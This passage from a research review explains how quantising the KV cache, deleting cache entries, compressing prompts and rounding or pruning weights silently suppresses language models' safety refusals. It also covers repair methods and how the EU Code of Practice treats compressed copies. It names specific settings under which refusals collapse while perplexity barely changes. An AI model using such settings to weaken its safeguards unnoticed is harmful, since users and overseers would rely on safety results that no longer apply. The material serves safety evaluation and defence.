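At 4 bits, 10 of the 11 models lost between 0.4% and 20.2% of their refusals, and Qwen-2.5-7B lost 85.5%. At 2 bits, the losses ranged from 49.8% to 95.8%.

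As with quantised weights, a count of lost refusals alone exaggerates the damage, because a model can also gain refusals. In the ten models that held up at 4 bits, the refusal rate changed by between −5.0 and +4.4 percentage points, and it rose in five of them. Yi-1.5-9B at 3 bits is a better example of a silent collapse than Mistral-7B, the paper's leading example. On another set of 520 requests, Yi-1.5-9B's refusal rate fell from 91.9% to 74.6%, while its perplexity rose only from 5.3 to 6.7. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals on the same requests while its perplexity rose by only 3%, but the refusal rates imply that it lost 50 refusals and gained 44.

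Qwen-2.5-7B did collapse, but this was easy to detect because its perplexity rose from 6.5 to about 45,000. It also refused 97.2% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, up from 4.8%, so it mostly no longer distinguished between the two.

The proposed explanation is that channels (positions in the lists of numbers) with very different ranges often share one rounding step. Suppose one channel ranges from 0 to 30 and another, which refusal depends on, ranges only from 0 to 0.9. At 4 bits, the shared step is 30/15 = 2, so every value in the second channel rounds to 0. With its own step of 0.9/15 = 0.06, the second channel would keep most of its detail.

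To find out whether separate steps would help a particular model, the researchers rounded one layer at a time and picked the layer that lost the most refusals. They then calculated

PCR = 1 − F_separate / F_shared

where F is the share of refusals lost with separate or shared steps in that layer. Gemma-2-9B had a PCR of 100%. Giving each group of 64 channels its own step cut its losses at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.7%, for about 3% more cache memory. Qwen-2.5-7B had a PCR of 54.5%, and the same remedy barely helped. Keeping the cache of its first two layers at 16 bits cut its losses at 4 bits from 90.3% to 1.9%, for 7% more memory. Phi-3.5-mini was more expensive to protect, because 15 of its 32 layers had to stay at 16 bits.

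All of this is suppression, because the same weights give the original answers again with a 16-bit cache, and the operator can rebuild that cache from the text of the conversation. Someone who uses the model through a website can't change the cache's precision or rebuild it, and may not know that the operator rounds it.

### Dropping parts of the cache

Operators can also delete the cache entries of some tokens. *AnchorKV* (Ni and Lao, 2026) reports that aggressive deletion can make a model less safe. To counter this, its method adds a penalty, when scoring which entries to keep, for those that point in directions associated with harmful prompts. With the penalty set to zero, it behaves exactly like the ordinary deletion method.

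Some apparent losses of refusal come from the way researchers count. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put about 2,000 tokens of harmless filler before each of 200 harmful requests, then kept only the first four cache entries and the last 30%. Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate fell from 98.0% to 80.5% when measured by keyword search, but went from 99.0% to 99.5% when a trained classifier labeled the same answers. The keyword search missed refusals that didn't use the usual phrases. A person checked the 56 answers on which the two methods disagreed and agreed with the classifier on 53.

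The gap was wider in Llama-3.2-3B, where the keyword count fell from 96% to 39% while the classifier's stayed at 100%. The gap disappeared when there was no filler, and when a different deletion method used attention to choose which entries to keep. But on another set of harmful requests, the classifier's count fell from 97.0% to 92.5%, so deletion isn't always harmless.

### Compressed prompts

Another way to save memory is to shorten the prompt before the model reads it. A separate network, called an encoder, turns the text into a smaller set of vectors, which the language model reads instead. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (Nguyen and Lin, 2026) tested two kinds of encoder, ICAE and ARC, on 156 harmful requests.

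| Model | Encoder | Refusals, plain text | Refusals, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | ICAE | 62.8% | 10.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | ARC | 20.5% | 9.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | ICAE | 97.4% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC | 96.2% | 36.5% |

The language model didn't change, so its full refusal rate returns if it gets the request as plain text. Nguyen and Lin compressed the whole request, which is a harsher test than ordinary use, where an operator compresses a long document and leaves the user's question as text.

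With ICAE, harmful requests that the model normally refused no longer activated its refusal direction. The researchers attribute this to encoder training, which rewards preserving what a text says but not whatever triggers a refusal.

They could also restore refusals without the plain text. They encoded each training prompt twice, with and without a remark that the request broke safety rules, and averaged the differences to get a direction Δ. A small classifier then estimated the probability p that a compressed vector m carried unsafe intent, and they shifted the vector accordingly:

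m′ = m + α p Δ

where α sets the strength. At the highest strength, Mistral-7B v0.2 refused 57.5% of HarmBench requests, up from 16.5% and equal to its rate on plain text. On AdvBench, another collection, it refused 81.2%, well above its original 62.7%.

That overshoot shows that steering adds a new push towards refusal rather than recovering the original behaviour. Part of its effect comes from the training prompts. But Nguyen and Lin reasonably call the loss "not irreversible". The classifier's only input is the compressed vectors, so information about whether a request is harmful must have survived compression.

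### Rounded and pruned weights

A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible patterns and a 4-bit number has 16, so each 4-bit value stands for an average of 4,096 possible originals. For a model with seven billion weights, the number of possible originals is 4,096 to the power of seven billion. No calculation on the 4-bit file alone can identify the original weights. A pruned weight is no easier to recover, since the file stores only a zero in its place.

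A developer can make the model refuse again without recovering its original weights, because many different settings of the weights would produce refusals. The quantised copies that Prosvirnin and colleagues tested still distinguished harmful from harmless requests about as well as the originals. If that holds for copies that have stopped refusing, a repair mainly has to make the model use this distinction when it answers, which shouldn't take much new information. Obscure facts are harder to restore, because someone has to supply each one again.

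The information needed to restore lost behaviour can come from the original model, as when NVIDIA trained a quantised model to imitate its 16-bit version. It can also come from safety examples, which restored refusal in a pruned Qwen model within 1 million tokens. A developer who still has the original could also repeat the rounding with harmful requests and refusals in the sample text, so that the method accounts for errors in refusal.

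*Q-resafe* (2025) tests quantised models and proposes a repair. According to *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, it found consistent losses of safety across 66 quantised versions. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) describes the repair as a patch to the quantised model that accounts for the model's precision.

Bonás and colleagues used a quantised copy of a model to correct the original. They recorded which requests led a 4-bit copy to propose harmful actions with software tools, and used those records to find a matching direction in the 16-bit model's activations. Adjusting Llama-3.1-8B along this direction cut its rate of harmful proposals in Arabic by about 22 percentage points, although they had used no Arabic examples to find it. The copy and the original evidently still had much in common.

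A repaired copy may refuse as often as the original but refuse different requests. Comparing overall refusal rates won't reveal this, so the developer has to compare the two models' responses to each request.

### Distilled and filtered models

In a distilled or filtered model, the missing content may never have entered the weights. A developer can fill a gap in a student model by distilling again on the missing subject, but only while the teacher is still available. Saved copies of the teacher's answers help only with subjects the developer already asked about. A company that distilled from a competitor's model over the internet can't distill from it again once the competitor retires the model or closes the company's account.

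Further training on the deleted text, or on something equivalent, can supply what a filter removed from a model's training data, and so can including such text in the prompt. Whether the filter remains effective therefore depends largely on how hard the text is to find.

Restoring refusal takes fairly little effort because safety examples are easy to write or download. Developers want dangerous knowledge to be hard to restore, but how hard it is depends on text they don't control.

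### What nobody kept

Some lost information cannot be restored because no copy of its source remains. If a developer deletes the unfiltered collection, nobody can check which harmless pages the filter removed or train an oracle model on the same data. Collecting the pages again gives a different result because websites change and disappear. Without snapshots from training, nobody can return to the point just before a behaviour weakened. Training again from the same data would produce a similar but not identical model.

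Model weights are cheap to store. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and one with 500 billion takes up about a terabyte. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Saved weights make it possible to reverse losses from later steps, such as quantisation, but recovering what training had already discarded would require the training data.

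Keeping the data is also risky, because the documents that a safety filter removed are a collection of dangerous text that a thief could use to undo the filtering. A developer could keep the documents under tight security, or keep only a list of what was deleted and why. The list would allow some checks on the filter but not retraining.

### Which version was tested

A safety result applies only to the version tested, which includes settings such as the cache format as well as the weights. With the same weights, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 62.5% of HarmBench requests with a 16-bit cache and 18.1% with a 4-bit one. On AdvBench, the model lost 0.2% of its refusals with an 8-bit cache that used evenly spaced rounding, and 30.3% with another 8-bit format available in vLLM, a widely used program for running models.

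A developer who publishes a refusal rate should therefore state the number format, the cache settings and any prompt compression. An operator who changes any of these should run the same harmful requests again and count how many responses change from refusal to compliance and how many change from compliance to refusal.

### When European rules accept an earlier assessment

The safety chapter of an EU code of practice sets out when a company may rely on the assessment of one model for another. The code helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes the code as voluntary and the safety chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

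Most small models used in compression experiments fall outside the chapter. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about a fourteenth of that, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

The chapter has no special rule for quantised or distilled copies. It has a general category of "similarly safe or safer" models, which a company compares with a "safe reference model". The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a summary by a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risk, sets out the conditions, which apply separately to each risk. The reference model must meet all of these:

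- It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The company has full insight into its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for a company's own models, and for others where the company has full technical access, including to the weights.
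- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three more:

- The company has identified the new model's risks and doesn't reasonably foresee a materially different risk scenario.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on all relevant light benchmarks, apart from minor gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
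- There are no known differences in design or behaviour that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to think it materially higher.

The company must also allow a safety margin for measurement error and incomplete information. If the reference model no longer qualifies as one, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that releases three models together. If the company shows that the largest, Opus, is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, most of the work is on Opus.

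If a model qualifies for every identified risk, the company doesn't have to make the report updates that the code otherwise requires every six months for its most capable models, or publish a summary of the model's safety report. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the company also doesn't need independent outside evaluators. It must still explain in its report to the AI Office why the model meets the conditions.

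A quantised copy would easily pass the benchmark condition, because compression rarely makes a model more capable. Whether it qualifies therefore depends on the condition about behaviour, which covers only *known* differences that increase risk. A large fall in refusals would increase risk, but a company that hasn't tested refusal may not know about it. The nine copies in Kadadekar's study that kept their text quality while refusing much less could qualify if the company hadn't tested refusal. A strict reading of the safety margin would prevent this by requiring a refusal test.

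A company that distills a student from a competitor's answers has seen only the teacher's outputs. It therefore lacks the full insight that the code requires and can't use the teacher as its reference model.

The code is less clear about changes to a model already on the market. The company must update its report if the model's capabilities or tendencies change materially, and must do so before release if the change is deliberate. The Future of Life Institute's summary lists further training, new tools and more computing power at run time as examples, but not compression. The full text, which the institute publishes as the *Safety & Security Chapter*, lets a company reuse earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". It also says that an assessment should consider the surrounding software and run-time computing resources, as far as the company can reasonably foresee them, because these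 can affect how well safeguards work. On that reading, a company that plans to run a model with a 4-bit cache should assess it with that cache.
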